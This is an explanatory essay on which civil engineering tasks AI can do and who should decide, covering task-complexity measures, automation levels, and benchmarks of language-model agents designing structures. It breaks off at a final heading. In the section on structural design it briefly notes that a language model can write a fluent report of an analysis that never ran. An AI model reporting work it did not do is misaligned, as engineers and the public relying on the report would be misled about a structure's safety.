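# AI in civil engineering: which tasks it can do, and who should decide

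## The question and the terms it needs

Civil engineering is the design, construction and maintenance of bridges, roads, railways, dams, tunnels and large buildings. Civil engineers have relied on computers for calculation for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) here means computer systems that learn patterns from data or text instead of following only the rules a programmer wrote. Engineers now also use AI to draft designs, check plans against building codes, find cracks in photographs of bridges, watch building sites for hazards, drive excavators and forecast project costs. In some of these uses an engineer can ignore the AI's suggestion, while in others a machine acts on the AI's output before anyone has looked at it.

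*Toward Integrated Human-machine Intelligence for Civil Engineering* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) identifies four gaps in what the profession knew about AI. Three concern the interface between people and AI, the difficulty of collecting training data, and the effects on the industry and its jobs. The gap that matters here, which the paper lists first, is that researchers had shown AI was useful in civil engineering but had paid "very little attention" to how people and AI should share responsibility for decisions as tasks vary in complexity. According to the paper, it was therefore unclear which tasks AI could assist or perform, and what role it should have in them.

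The paper draws three research questions from this gap. What are the characteristics of the tasks that have benefited from AI? Which tasks may be unable to benefit? How can engineers use existing AI to make successful decisions on complex tasks? None of them is about who should hold the power to decide, although the paragraph before them largely is, so answering them would leave half of the gap open.

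The evidence for the gap is limited. Zhang and colleagues did a focused literature review and then held a panel discussion among seven researchers, each with three to fifteen years' experience developing AI for civil engineering. They mention no owner, contractor or regulator on the panel, and they name the lack of quantitative analysis as the paper's limitation. Their "unknown" is best read as the considered judgement of a few specialists at one point in time.

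### Two meanings of adaptability

The paper uses the word "adaptability" in two ways. Its aim is to characterise civil engineering tasks by their "AI adaptability", meaning how well a task suits AI. It also attributes adaptability "in various contexts" to human beings, where the word means the capacity to adjust when conditions change.

AI can suit a task and still perform poorly when the task changes. Measuring cracks in photographs suits AI because the images resemble one another and the question is always the same. Yet a system trained on images of dry concrete in daylight may do poorly on wet concrete under a lamp, where an inspector would wipe the surface and look again. A useful definition of AI adaptability covers both fit and change. It is how far engineers can fit AI to a task and still have it perform as the task's complexity changes. A successful demonstration on one fixed version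 of a task is evidence of fit, but it is little evidence of how the AI will perform after the task changes.

### Counting complexity

That definition needs a measure of complexity. The usual one comes from Wood's *Task complexity* (1986), which breaks every task down into products, acts and information cues. A product is the result of the work, such as a chosen beam. An act is a step with a purpose. A cue is a piece of information that someone needs to make a judgement during the task. Three measures follow from these elements.

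Component complexity is the amount of information that the acts require. With n acts, and c₁ standing for the number of distinct cues in act 1, c₂ for those in act 2 and so on:

TC₁ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Coordinative complexity is the amount of dependence among the acts. If r₁ is the number of other acts on which act 1 depends, and so on:

TC₂ = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Dynamic complexity is the amount by which the first two measures shift while the work goes on. One simple version adds the two ranges:

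TC₃ = (highest TC₁ − lowest TC₁) + (highest TC₂ − lowest TC₂)

A weighted sum gives the total, TC = αTC₁ + βTC₂ + γTC₃.

Later researchers differ on the details. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) counts cues and links as above and follows Wood in setting α at 1 and β at 2, so a link between acts has twice the weight of a cue. The idea of measuring change as the gap between the highest and lowest values comes from *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023). However, that paper measures coordinative complexity by counting the steps in a task, not the links between them. It also does not add the three measures together, because nobody has established how they relate.

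For example, suppose an engineer is sizing a steel beam that spans 6 metres between two supports and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. The first act is to calculate the greatest bending moment from two cues, the load and the span. The moment is the load per metre times the square of the span, divided by eight, which gives 45 kilonewton-metres. The second act is to choose the lightest section that is strong enough, using three cues: the moment, the strength of the steel and the manufacturer's table of sections. The third is to check how far the beam will sag, using five cues: the load, the span, the stiffness of the steel, the stiffness that comes from the section's shape, and the permitted sag. TC₁ is therefore 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. TC₂ is 2, because the choice of section depends on the moment and the sag check depends on the section. TC₃ is 0, because nothing changes while the engineer works.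 With a weight of 1 for TC₁ and 2 for TC₂, the total is 14.

Replacing a road bridge over a working railway is another kind of job. A coarse breakdown might run as follows.

| Act | Cues | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Survey the old bridge and the ground | old drawings, measured dimensions, soil borings, buried cables | none |
| 2. Agree a closure of the track | timetable, dates on offer, hours on offer, arrangements for cutting the power | none |
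| 3. Design the new bridge | survey results, road loads, clearance above trains, design code, hours of closure | 1, 2 |
| 4. Plan the crane lift | weight of the new deck, crane capacity, ground strength, position of overhead wires | 1, 3 |
| 5. Remove the old deck | state of the deck, proof that trains have stopped, proof that the power is off | 2, 4 |
| 6. Lift in the new deck | wind speed, load on the crane, position of the bearings, hours left | 4, 5 |
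| 7. Inspect the track and hand it back | track alignment, measured clearance, loose debris, closing time | 2, 6 |

TC₁ is 28 and TC₂ is 10, so the total is 48 with the same weights if nothing goes wrong. If the wind rises after the old deck has come out, the crew must replan the lift. This adds an act with perhaps four cues (the forecast, the hours left, the crane's wind limits, and the hours the crew may still work). The new act depends on act 5, and act 6 now depends on the new act. TC₁ rises to 32 and TC₂ to 12, so TC₃ is 4 + 2 = 6.

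The bridge has nearly three times the component complexity of the beam and five times the coordinative complexity. Counting steps instead of links, as Salimzadeh and colleagues do, would give the beam 3 and the bridge 7, a much smaller difference. Links are the better guide here because the bridge's difficulty comes more from how delays carry over between steps than from the number of steps. A slow demolition leaves less time for the lift, and a late lift leaves less time to hand back the track.

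The absolute numbers deserve little weight. Act 3 alone covers many beams, each with its own ten cues, and a finer breakdown would multiply the total. Salimzadeh and colleagues concede that identifying cues and steps can be subjective, and they worked through 30 articles before settling on their rules. The counts are useful for comparing two jobs broken down in equal detail, but not for setting a score above which AI should not do the job.

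Some evidence suggests that what they measure matters. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks on factory data, with complexity scores of 3, 9 and 31. Some used a chatbot and the others used a dashboard of charts. On the simplest task, the chatbot group scored 93% for accuracy and the dashboard group 86%. On the hardest, the scores were 47% and 50%, too close to tell apart. The chatbot users were also no longer faster on that task, though they still reported a lighter mental workload. These were factory tasks with data that did not change, so the result applies to a bridge closure only by analogy.

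Most of the laboratory research is also limited to jobs like the beam. Salimzadeh and colleagues reviewed 127 articles reporting experiments on decisions that people make with AI. They found that few accounted for task complexity, and that 95% of the tasks scored between 0 and 2 for dynamic complexity.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, conclude from the literature that the more complex a task is, the less it suits full automation. The same literature suggests that people also find it harder to spot and correct an AI's errors as complexity rises. Part of the case against full automation long predates present systems, since the claim that automated systems are brittle in changing conditions is cited to Cummings and Bruni (2009). Better AI does not remove people's difficulty in checking complex work, so putting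 a person in charge of a complex task does not by itself ensure that the AI's errors are caught.

### What the counts leave out

Wood's measures suit a task that one person performs. The railway job involves many parties, and the things they work on also affect each other. Removing the old deck takes weight off its supports, which may then shift. The crane presses on ground that may also hold up the track. Trains on a neighbouring line shake both. These are examples of multi-entity interaction, in which people, structures, machines and the environment affect one another within a task. Counting the links between acts shows that the lift follows the demolition, but not that the demolition may have moved the supports that the new deck will sit on.

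*Task Complexity* (Haerem, Pentland and Miller, 2015) extended the concept to several actors by modelling a task as a network in which particular actors carry out actions and process cues. Its index counts the pathways through the network, which multiply much faster than the actions do. *Cyber-Human System for Remote Collaborators* (2020) applies the idea to a helper guiding a worker from a distance, where each remark or action by one produces cues for the other. This is closer to a building site, where much of what a crane operator needs to know is what someone else has just done.

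Stakeholders add another kind of difficulty, because owners, designers, contractors, regulators, workers and the public have different powers, duties and interests. In the table above, the hours of closure are a single cue, but in practice a contractor who wants slack in the programme negotiates them with a railway that loses traffic with every hour. More data will not settle the negotiation, because the parties want different things. The blog Eight to Late (2008) summarises a project management model in which stakeholders and the project team are separate dimensions of a project's complexity, alongside its mission, organisation and delivery.

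The measures also leave out the stakes. Designing a beam for a garden shed can have the same counts as designing one over a railway, though a mistake in the second could do far more harm. Salimzadeh and colleagues list this among the limits of their framework. The measures leave out judgement too, and some industries have tried to add it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity* describes a measure for emergency procedures in nuclear power plants that starts with information, logic and number of actions, much as Wood did. It then adds the level of system knowledge an operator needs and the difficulty of establishing the criteria for an engineering decision. Higher scores go with more human error in full-scale simulators. Civil engineers also have difficulty establishing criteria whenever the code does not quite cover their case.

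### Advising, sharing and taking over

Engineers can give AI a larger or smaller part in any of this work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a person used to do. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first. It then always informs the person at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and itself determines whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 it acts without consulting or informing the person.

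A system may do one part of a job alone and leave another part wholly to people, so a single scale of automation levels can't fully describe it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The model was intended to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

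Three plainer terms, advising, taking over and sharing, are enough to compare engineering tasks. AI advises when it recommends and a person decides, which covers levels 2 to 5. It takes over when it decides and acts without approval of each decision, which covers levels 6 to 10. A right of veto at these levels is worth having, but a person who doesn't use it hasn't thereby approved the decision. Sharing means that the person and the AI each decide part of a task. It has no level of its own because each level describes a single decision, and sharing occurs only when a task contains several. For example, if software picks the 200 photographs out of 10,000 that a bridge inspector will see, and the inspector judges whether the cracks in them matter, they share the task, because the software has decided that nobody will look at the other 9,800. A long exchange between an engineer and a chatbot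 is still advice if the engineer then makes the whole decision.

The example that Zhang and colleagues work out most fully comes from nuclear power plants. Most plants have software that detects faults in sensors and components. When it flags an anomaly, experienced operators find the cause and draw up a recovery plan. According to Zhang and colleagues, this puts a heavy mental load on operators, who must follow many fast-changing sources of data, and the plant can hardly record or reuse what they learn in making a diagnosis. The authors propose to extract patterns from records of how operators reached past diagnoses and to build them into the detection system. The system would then identify root causes itself and recommend several recovery plans. Operators would only have to choose among the recommended actions, using common sense and knowledge of the context that the learning algorithm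 lacks. (The paper sketches a similar division for site safety, with a human manager deciding on the strength of AI measurements.)

Of the four stages, the AI would do nearly all the gathering and analysis and operate at level 3 for the choice, while people would keep control of the action, so the AI's role would be to advise. This is only a proposal. According to the paper, it is unclear how to feed material such as operating memos into the models, and the interactions between plant systems make operators' reasoning hard to record.

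The division also has a weakness, because it relies on the operators' grasp of context but relieves them of the monitoring that gives them much of it. Irons and colleagues report that automating the gathering of information, and sometimes its analysis, can improve a worker's awareness of the situation, while automating the decision tends to reduce it. A person who steps in only when the system fails may not know enough to correct the failure. On that evidence, the nuclear proposal puts the automation in roughly the right place, provided that operators can still see the data behind the shortlist and have time to look at it. The same review finds more broadly that automating a decision brings fewer benefits and more problems than automating any of the other three stages. Parasuraman and colleagues recommended low to moderate levels of automation for high-stakes decisions and actions.

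### Authority, responsibility and liability

"Who decides?" can be a question about authority, responsibility or liability. Decision authority is the power to accept, reject or carry out an option. On the night of the bridge lift, the lift supervisor had this authority and could stop the crane. Decision responsibility is the duty to make a decision properly and to answer for it afterwards, and the supervisor had that too. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be penalised when a decision causes harm. It may fall mainly on the contractor who employed the supervisor, even though the contractor's directors took no part in the decision that night.

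AI can further separate authority from responsibility. Suppose a control system locks a crane whenever the wind exceeds a set speed. The system has authority over that one decision, since its output takes effect without anyone's consent. But it has no duty to answer for the result and no money to pay for any damage. Responsibility lies with whoever chose the limit and approved the system for the job, perhaps months earlier in an office. Engineers can delegate authority to software, but people and firms must still answer for the result.

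It is dangerous to hold someone responsible for a decision they do not really control. Irons and colleagues draw on earlier work for the principle that people should have control over the decisions they are held responsible for, above all when the stakes are high. American licensing law has a related idea in "responsible charge", which requires an engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. Signing off on a decision does not by itself give someone this control. The nuclear operators in Zhang's example would have real authority only if they could reject every plan on the list, and had the time and knowledge to see when they should. People also tend to accept automated advice without checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias, which can weaken their control even when they have full formal authority.

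### Language models, agents and present use

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues could still describe AI as a system that generates simple responses after people have labelled large amounts of data for it. That description fits a program that sorts photographs into cracked and sound, but not a language model, which is an AI system that has learned from very large quantities of text and produces text or code in answer to a request. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a structural analysis program or access to a project's files. It takes a step, reads the result and continues until the task is finished. A model's role depends more on the permissions a firm grants it than on the model itself. When a model suggests a beam size in a chat window, it advises. When the same model runs the analysis, alters the drawing and sends it to the fabricator, it has taken over the task and made many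 small choices that nobody approved.

Surveys from 2026 show that use of AI in construction is growing, but their estimates of its extent differ widely. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026), published by the surveyors' body RICS, analyses 1,883 responses from construction professionals around the world. Of these respondents, 39% reported early pilots in their organisations, 19% reported regular use in specific processes (up from 12% a year earlier) and about 4% reported widespread or full use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share of US construction workers who use generative AI for their jobs at 43.5% in the second quarter of 2026. That was up from 37.4% a year before but down from 51.4% in the previous quarter, which is a reason not to read much into any single figure.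 *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (CIOB, 2026) reports a survey of British building firms by the Federation of Master Builders and the Chartered Institute of Building (CIOB), in which 57% used AI more than they had a year earlier and 22% did not use it at all. *AI in Construction* (Construction Equipment, 2026) reports a poll by the tool-maker DeWalt of about 3,400 people in the construction trades worldwide, only 8% of whom used AI. Much of the variation is probably due to differences in who was surveyed and what was counted, since a firm can run a pilot while few of its workers use the software. RICS also has its own AI standard, which makes a named surveyor responsible for AI-assisted work, but 26% of the construction respondents to its survey did not know that the standard existed.

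## Structural design by AI agents

Structural design means choosing a structure's layout, materials and member sizes so that it carries its loads, stays stiff enough to use and meets the building code. Finite-element software does most of the arithmetic by dividing the structure into small pieces and calculating how far each one moves and how much force it carries. People still do much of the remaining work. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies three steps that hinder automation: turning a client's intentions into numbers, interpreting the code, and reconciling results from different programs.

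AI agents now attempt these steps, though some cover only the early ones. In *Can AI Co-Design Structures?*, Block (2026) connected an agent to a structural modelling program. A typed request produces a model with separate building elements that an engineer can inspect and edit, but the results are preliminary. Other agents also analyse the structure, check it against the design code and write a report.

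### From brief to report

To illustrate the stages, suppose an engineer asks an agent for a single steel beam that spans 12 metres, carries 10 kilonewtons per metre and rests on supports that let its ends rotate.

The agent first has to turn the brief into requirements. It should ask for the load or the design code if the brief omits either. It may also misread the brief, for example by confusing a span with a total length, a mistake that Luo and colleagues mention. If it takes the 12-metre span as the total length of two equal spans, it will enter a span of 6 metres. Halving the span reduces the maximum bending moment to a quarter, from 180 kilonewton-metres to 45.

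Next the agent builds a computer model from joints, members, material properties, supports and loads. A wrong support can cause a similarly serious error. If the agent models the beam's ends as rigidly fixed when they can actually rotate, the mid-span moment in the model is 60 kilonewton-metres, but the real beam has to resist 180.

Before the calculation, the program that Luo and colleagues wrote checks that the model has joints, at least one support and a load. This mostly detects missing parts, so both faulty beams would probably pass. Their system therefore also draws the structure and waits for the user to confirm its dimensions, supports and loads, which gives the user a chance to catch either mistake.

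The solver then calculates forces and movements. It is ordinary software that gives the same answer every time for the same input, but its data or the code connecting it to the agent can be wrong. An engineer told Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS, 2026), a confidential reporting scheme, about analysis software that held the wrong properties for a steel section. To guard against such faults, Luo and colleagues ran ten standard problems through their solver and compared the answers with textbook formulas or a separate program, allowing differences of 1% to 3%.

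The code check compares the results with limits. In Luo and colleagues' system, a beam of this kind may sag by up to 1/250 of its span, or 48 millimetres. An agent can apply the wrong clause or leave out a check. The last stage is the report, where a language model can write a fluent account of an analysis even if the analysis never ran.

Mistakes in the first two stages are especially hard to catch, because the later stages compare the design with the model and not with the brief. The same difficulty arises in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the probability P that a component will fail when its loads and strength are uncertain. Engineers often restate this probability as a reliability index, β = −Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.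 A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 gives an index of about 3.1. In this system, language models state the problem, choose a method and write the code, and the user confirms or corrects the key steps. Only a solver run can produce the probability, so the language models cannot invent it. But if the agent states the failure condition wrongly and the user misses the error, the solver will return a precise probability for the wrong condition.

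### A slab with half its reinforcement

Engineers made mistakes of this kind before they had language models. CROSS report 886, from 2020, concerns a large house in which a concrete transfer slab held up a wall that did not continue down to the foundations. The wall was blockwork, but the designer modelled it as concrete. The designer did this to save time, according to *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025).

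The designer then exported the slab to a second program, which replaced the wall with a line of equivalent stiffness. In the model, this line acted as a very stiff beam across the slab, as deep as the wall was high. The software therefore underestimated how much the slab would sag and how much steel it required. The contractor built the slab with about half the reinforcement it needed.

Engineers found the error because the wall cracked, when a further 75 millimetres of screed was about to be laid on the slab. They installed temporary props and later put a heavy steel beam under the wall, which required taking down ceilings and rerouting services.

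The software had correctly analysed a model that did not match the building. Expert comments published with the report note that a quick look at the stresses in the wall would have shown they were wrong for masonry. Livesey, head of operations at CROSS, says the work also lacked a check of the modelling concept, basic hand calculations, an independent review of the model, and experienced oversight of the final drawings. Any of these might have caught the error, and none depends on who or what built the model. The case also shows why AI agents should be compared with engineers as they work in practice, under time pressure and sometimes without a checker.

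### Completing the whole workflow

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, July 2026) tested how often agents get from the brief to the end without such a break. StructureClaw is a set of tools and written guidance for structural engineering agents, and StructureClaw-Bench is a set of 150 scenarios for testing them. Fifty are well-specified requests for beams, trusses, frames and similar structures. Another fifty have missing, contradictory or otherwise awkward information, and the last fifty supply the structure as an image or a drawing file. An agent succeeds only if it passes every check that the scenario requires.

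Nine language models attempted each of the well-specified requests three times under two conditions. In one, the agent could use specialised guidance for the type of structure, such as which information it needs and what it should produce. In the other, it had only general structural guidance and guidance on the analysis requested. Each percentage below is a share of 1,350 attempts.

| The attempt produced | General guidance only | Specialised guidance |
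|---|---|---|
| A model | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Analysis results | 63.4% | 92.3% |
| A model that matches the reference | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Solver results that match the reference | 24.4% | 83.6% |
| Everything the task required | 22.0% | 82.9% |

The check behind the 87.0% is easy to pass, since a model needs only enough joints and members. Most of the loss comes when the benchmark compares the model with a reference. Joints must lie within 5 centimetres of their reference positions, member properties and loads must be within 5%, and nothing may be missing or added.

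This is stricter than engineering practice, because a competent engineer might divide a beam into more pieces than the reference does, get the same forces and still fail the test. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that valid alternatives exist. Some of the gain from specialised guidance may therefore come from steering agents towards the reference's conventions. However, with general guidance alone, more than a third of attempts produced no analysis results, which would be a failure under any convention.

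The guidance mattered more than the choice among most of the models. Every model scored 41 to 85 percentage points higher with it. The best score was 40.0% without it (Claude Opus 4.8) and 97.3% with it (GLM-5.2). When Qin and colleagues put GLM-5.2 into a different agent program with the same engineering tools and guidance, it scored 96.7% but took about twice as long. The conditions with and without guidance differ in several respects, so the experiment can't establish which part of the guidance raised the scores.

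Even with specialised guidance, 231 attempts failed. The first error was in the structural model in 212 of them, where the model was either missing or different from the reference, and in the numerical results in only eight. Earlier tests without a dedicated solver showed a different pattern. Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan, writing in STRUCTURE magazine, gave GPT-5 drawings of five structures that can't be solved by simple equilibrium and asked it to solve each one three times. GPT-5 read the dimensions, supports and loads correctly and wrote its own program to do the calculation. Its answers were often wrong, sometimes by a lot, and could change between attempts. An established solver removes much of the risk of arithmetic errors, so the structural model becomes the main thing to check.

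Agents usually noticed when information was missing. They asked a question 95.8% of the time when a scenario called for one, and held back from running an analysis 97.9% of the time when they should have. But they completed only 82.6% of these scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 passed every check on asking and holding back but still completed only 84.7%, so its failures were in other parts of the job.

The 82.6% needs some caution because a language model judged whether the agents' wording met the requirements, and this was the check that agents most often failed first. The judge, GLM-5.2, also had the highest score of the nine models on these scenarios. Qin and colleagues have not calibrated its judgments against those of professional engineers.

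The agents had more trouble with drawings. Six combinations of agent and vision model completed 53.2% of these scenarios on average, ranging from 13.3% to 76.7%. They succeeded on 46.7% of attempts with images and 68.5% with DXF files, a common format for computer drawings, though the two groups contained different structures. The agents identified the type of structure in 79.8% of attempts but accurately reproduced the structure, including its joints, supports and loads, in only 53.5%.

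### Giving a physics program the verdict

Once an agent has a model, it can use the solver to improve the design as well as analyse it. Luo and colleagues tested this on 44 small cases, including beams, trusses and low frames. A single prompt, one agent with tools and a team of five agents each produced designs that met the code 56.8% of the time. The researchers then sent each violation back to the language model with its size and a direction for the repair, for example that the beam sagged 21% too far and needed a deeper section. Compliance rose to 98.6%, and the designs used about 6% less material.

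About six of the 440 runs still failed, all of them on frames. The initial layout caused these failures, and the system could change only member sizes, so it marked the designs as failed and left them to the engineer.

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) extended the idea to whole buildings and to layout changes. In its system, PE-Loop (Physics-Engine-in-the-Loop), the language model can only propose changes. A physics program analyses each proposal, and a design counts as successful only if the program accepts it.

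The language model first reads the brief and chooses either a core, a stiff shaft usually placed around the lifts, or a shear wall, a solid wall that resists sideways forces. An ordinary search then finds the column size from 45 options, from 0.30 to 2.50 metres square in steps of 50 millimetres. The search tests the largest column first. If that column passes, it tests the middle of the range, keeps the half that contains the smallest passing size, and repeats until one size remains. This takes at most six tests, and one more confirms the result.

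If even the largest column fails, the language model is told which checks failed and picks one repair. It can alter the beams or the grade of concrete, add a core or a wall, reshape the core, or change the whole system that resists sideways forces. It can make up to three repairs and run up to 15 tests in total. If it runs out, it must report that it found no acceptable design.

The search assumes that a thicker column never makes the worst result worse. If that is false for some building, the search may miss the smallest acceptable column, but it can't return a design that fails, because the physics program confirms the final choice.

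For each check j, the program calculates a margin:

ρⱼ = sⱼ × (limitⱼ − valueⱼ) / |limitⱼ|

Here sⱼ is +1 if the limit is a maximum and −1 if it is a minimum. A margin of zero or more means that the design passes that check. The verdict depends on the smallest margin:

V = min(ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρₘ)

The program accepts the design only if V is at least zero. For example, a building might have three checks, with limits chosen here for easy arithmetic.

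| Check | Limit | First design | Margin | Revised design | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement of a storey, divided by its height | at most 0.0020 | 0.0015 | +0.25 | 0.0014 | +0.30 |
| Twisting ratio | at most 1.50 | 1.35 | +0.10 | 1.38 | +0.08 |
| Earthquake force, divided by weight | at least 0.0160 | 0.0152 | −0.05 | 0.0168 | +0.05 |

The first design has an average margin of +0.10, but V is −0.05, so the program rejects it. The revised design twists slightly more, but V rises to +0.05 and the program accepts it. Under this rule, a large margin on one check cannot make up for failing another. Building codes work the same way, so a very stiff building still violates the code if it exceeds the limit on twisting.

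### Results on VB-Bench

Jiang and colleagues tested PE-Loop on VB-Bench, a collection of 3,577 buildings. Of these, 832 are synthetic, 2,010 are reconstructed from the literature, 658 are based on real buildings and 77 are towers with complex shapes. The limits come from the codes of China, Europe, the United States, Japan, India and New Zealand, and each limit has a clause number that a reader can look up.

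The researchers used an exhaustive search without a language model to sort 3,216 of the buildings by difficulty. Resizing members was enough for 1,836 of them, 345 needed an extra core or wall, and the search found no solution within the permitted changes for the remaining 1,035. The main scores come from 130 of the 345 buildings that needed a core or wall, because only that group revealed differences between the systems. In tests with one of the language models, every system passed at least 93% of a sample of the easier buildings and none of 20 very tall ones. The main scores therefore apply to buildings of medium difficulty, not to buildings in general.

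The competitors were four general-purpose coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. They could call the same physics program up to 15 times but decided for themselves when to stop and what to submit. Each system ran with four language models and attempted every building three times. The table compares PE-Loop with Claude Code. The columns headed "code checks" give the share of designs that met the limits used in the loop, and the other columns give the share that also passed the final checks described below.

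| Language model | PE-Loop, code checks | PE-Loop, all checks | Claude Code, code checks | Claude Code, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3% | 35.6% | 83.9% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4% | 23.6% | 56.2% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9% | 27.2% | 86.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1% | 28.2% | 54.1% | 18.2% |

PE-Loop's results depend much less on the language model than its competitors' results. Codex, for instance, passed the code checks 83.3% of the time with GLM 5.2 Fast and 14.1% with Qwen3.8-Flash. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to who decides whether a design passes. That is probably part of the reason, but the competitors also had more freedom to waste time. Each attempt was limited to 30 minutes, and one of the competitors, Openclaw, ran out of time on 93% of its attempts with Kimi K3. In these figures, an attempt counts as a failure whether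 the agent was too slow or accepted a bad design.

In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept the loop, the budget and the language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) the same, but had a language model decide whether to accept each design instead of the physics program. This judge was given the brief, the code limits and the design, but no simulation results. Over 180 attempts it accepted 89 designs, of which 52 (58.43%) violated the code. A stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did little better, with 41 of its 72 accepted designs violating the code. When the physics program decided, 140 attempts succeeded and no accepted design violated the code.

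The zero was guaranteed, because the same physics program graded the results. The judges also had a very hard task. An engineer who had to approve a tall building from its dimensions, without any analysis, would make mistakes too. The experiment is good evidence against letting a language model approve a structure by reading its description, but it does not show how well a model would judge if it could read the solver's results.

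Jiang and colleagues compared PE-Loop, which uses a language model, with plain search on 59 easier buildings, where resizing is enough. Both found acceptable designs for 98.31% of the buildings. PE-Loop needed far fewer tests, and more of its designs passed a later wind check (72%, against at most 31% for the searches), but its designs used 5.66% more concrete. The language model is mainly useful for choosing among layouts when only a few tests are practical.

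### Why accepted designs fail the final checks

In 390 attempts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PE-Loop produced 356 accepted designs, all of which met every limit in the loop. Only 139 of them also passed three checks that the loop had never applied. The other 217 failed at least one of those checks.

Two of these checks simulate the building's movement over time. Inside the loop, the program represents an earthquake mostly as steady sideways forces, which is quick to calculate, but the final check shakes the model with a recorded earthquake scaled to suit the site. Of the 356 designs, 237 passed this check and 273 passed a similar one with varying wind. These simulations take ten to a hundred times as long as the simple analysis, so Jiang and colleagues kept the earthquake simulation out of the loop.

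The third check removed the most designs, although it needs no simulation. It applies a clause in the Chinese codes that requires a beam's clear length between columns to be at least four times its depth, because short, deep beams tend to fail suddenly in an earthquake. Only 181 designs met this requirement.

PE-Loop breaks the clause because it tries thicker columns before it tries a new layout, and its standard building template sets the depth of a beam at 0.8 times the width of the column. With columns 6 metres apart and 1 metre wide, the beam has a clear length of 5 metres and a depth of 0.8 metres, a ratio of 6.25. Widening the columns to 1.5 metres reduces the clear length to 4.5 metres and increases the depth to 1.2 metres, so the ratio drops to 3.75, which breaches the clause. The loop accepts the change because thicker columns make the building stiffer. On the set of 59 easier buildings,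 every system, including the competitors, broke the clause in at least 42% of its otherwise acceptable designs.

Jiang and colleagues then built the clause into the loop by limiting the sizes of beams and columns before each test. The number of accepted designs fell from 356 to 240, but the number that passed every check rose from 139 to 177, which raised the pass rate from 39% to about 74%. Average concrete use fell by about a tenth. Strict checks are therefore less useful when they leave out a rule, because the search can then produce designs that pass but are unsound, and with enough attempts it often will.

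### Newer models

Each of these scores applies to a particular model at a particular date. Qin and colleagues used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Jiang and colleagues ran their tests in early September 2026, mostly with versions named "Flash" or "Fast". Neither group tested Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that month.

*AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (Gallagher, 2026) provides evidence about that model from a related task, technical drawing. Gallagher, who has a background in architecture, tested 13 models. In spring 2026, the best of them produced only crude drawings. By October, Opus 5.5 could draw permit-quality architectural plans for a simple building, given skilled guidance. Drafting differs from structural design and from extracting a structural model from a drawing, but such rapid improvement makes it unwise to treat the 53.2% on StructureClaw's drawings as a lasting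 limit.

Stronger models may also narrow other gaps. An agent could calculate a beam's span-to-depth ratio without being told to, and a more capable one might do so routinely. It is less clear that a better model could work without the solver, because the stronger judge in Jiang and colleagues' experiment was wrong almost as often as the weaker one.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The largest omission in VB-Bench is a check of the building model itself. The final checks use the same physical model as the loop, so they can't detect a mistake in it, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The under-reinforced slab involved this kind of mistake, because a blockwork wall had been modelled as concrete. A physics program given that model would have accepted the slab, and repeating the analysis with a recorded earthquake would not have revealed the mistake. PE-Loop avoids some modelling errors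 by building every frame from a template, but templates have faults too. One of the paper's illustrations, a frame based on Hilversum town hall in the Netherlands, came out as four separate pieces that moved independently.

The analysis is also simple. It treats members as elastic, meaning that they spring back after any load, but in a strong earthquake concrete cracks and steel yields. It also leaves out the soil beneath the building, which can settle or soften the shaking. The system does not report the forces in individual members, so it can't apply the code's limit on column compression. The listed checks don't cover slab reinforcement either. StructureClaw-Bench compares models and forces in more detail, but Qin and colleagues leave nonlinear behaviour, wider code compliance and full-scale projects to later work.

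Construction sequence is missing as well. CROSS's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame* describes a firm that reviewed another engineer's design for a multi-storey frame on a transfer slab and found that the designer had not properly considered the order of construction. The order matters because a typical computer model loads the finished frame all at once, so the upper floors help the slab carry the weight. On site, the lower floors are built first, before the upper floors can help. An agent's design may pass every check on the finished building and still be unsafe to build.

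Finally, the tests include nobody who can object to a design. In the version of PE-Loop without the beam clause, half of the columns were at least 1.275 metres wide. An architect would question how much floor space they took up, and an owner would object to the lost rent. The language model can add a core or a wall in a single action, but in a real project that change can move corridors, block windows and reopen decisions that the client has already approved. The 130 hardest solvable buildings in the main test are the ones that need such a change. The benchmarks include much of the component complexity of structural design and some of the links between its steps, but very little of the negotiation.

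### Who checks and who decides

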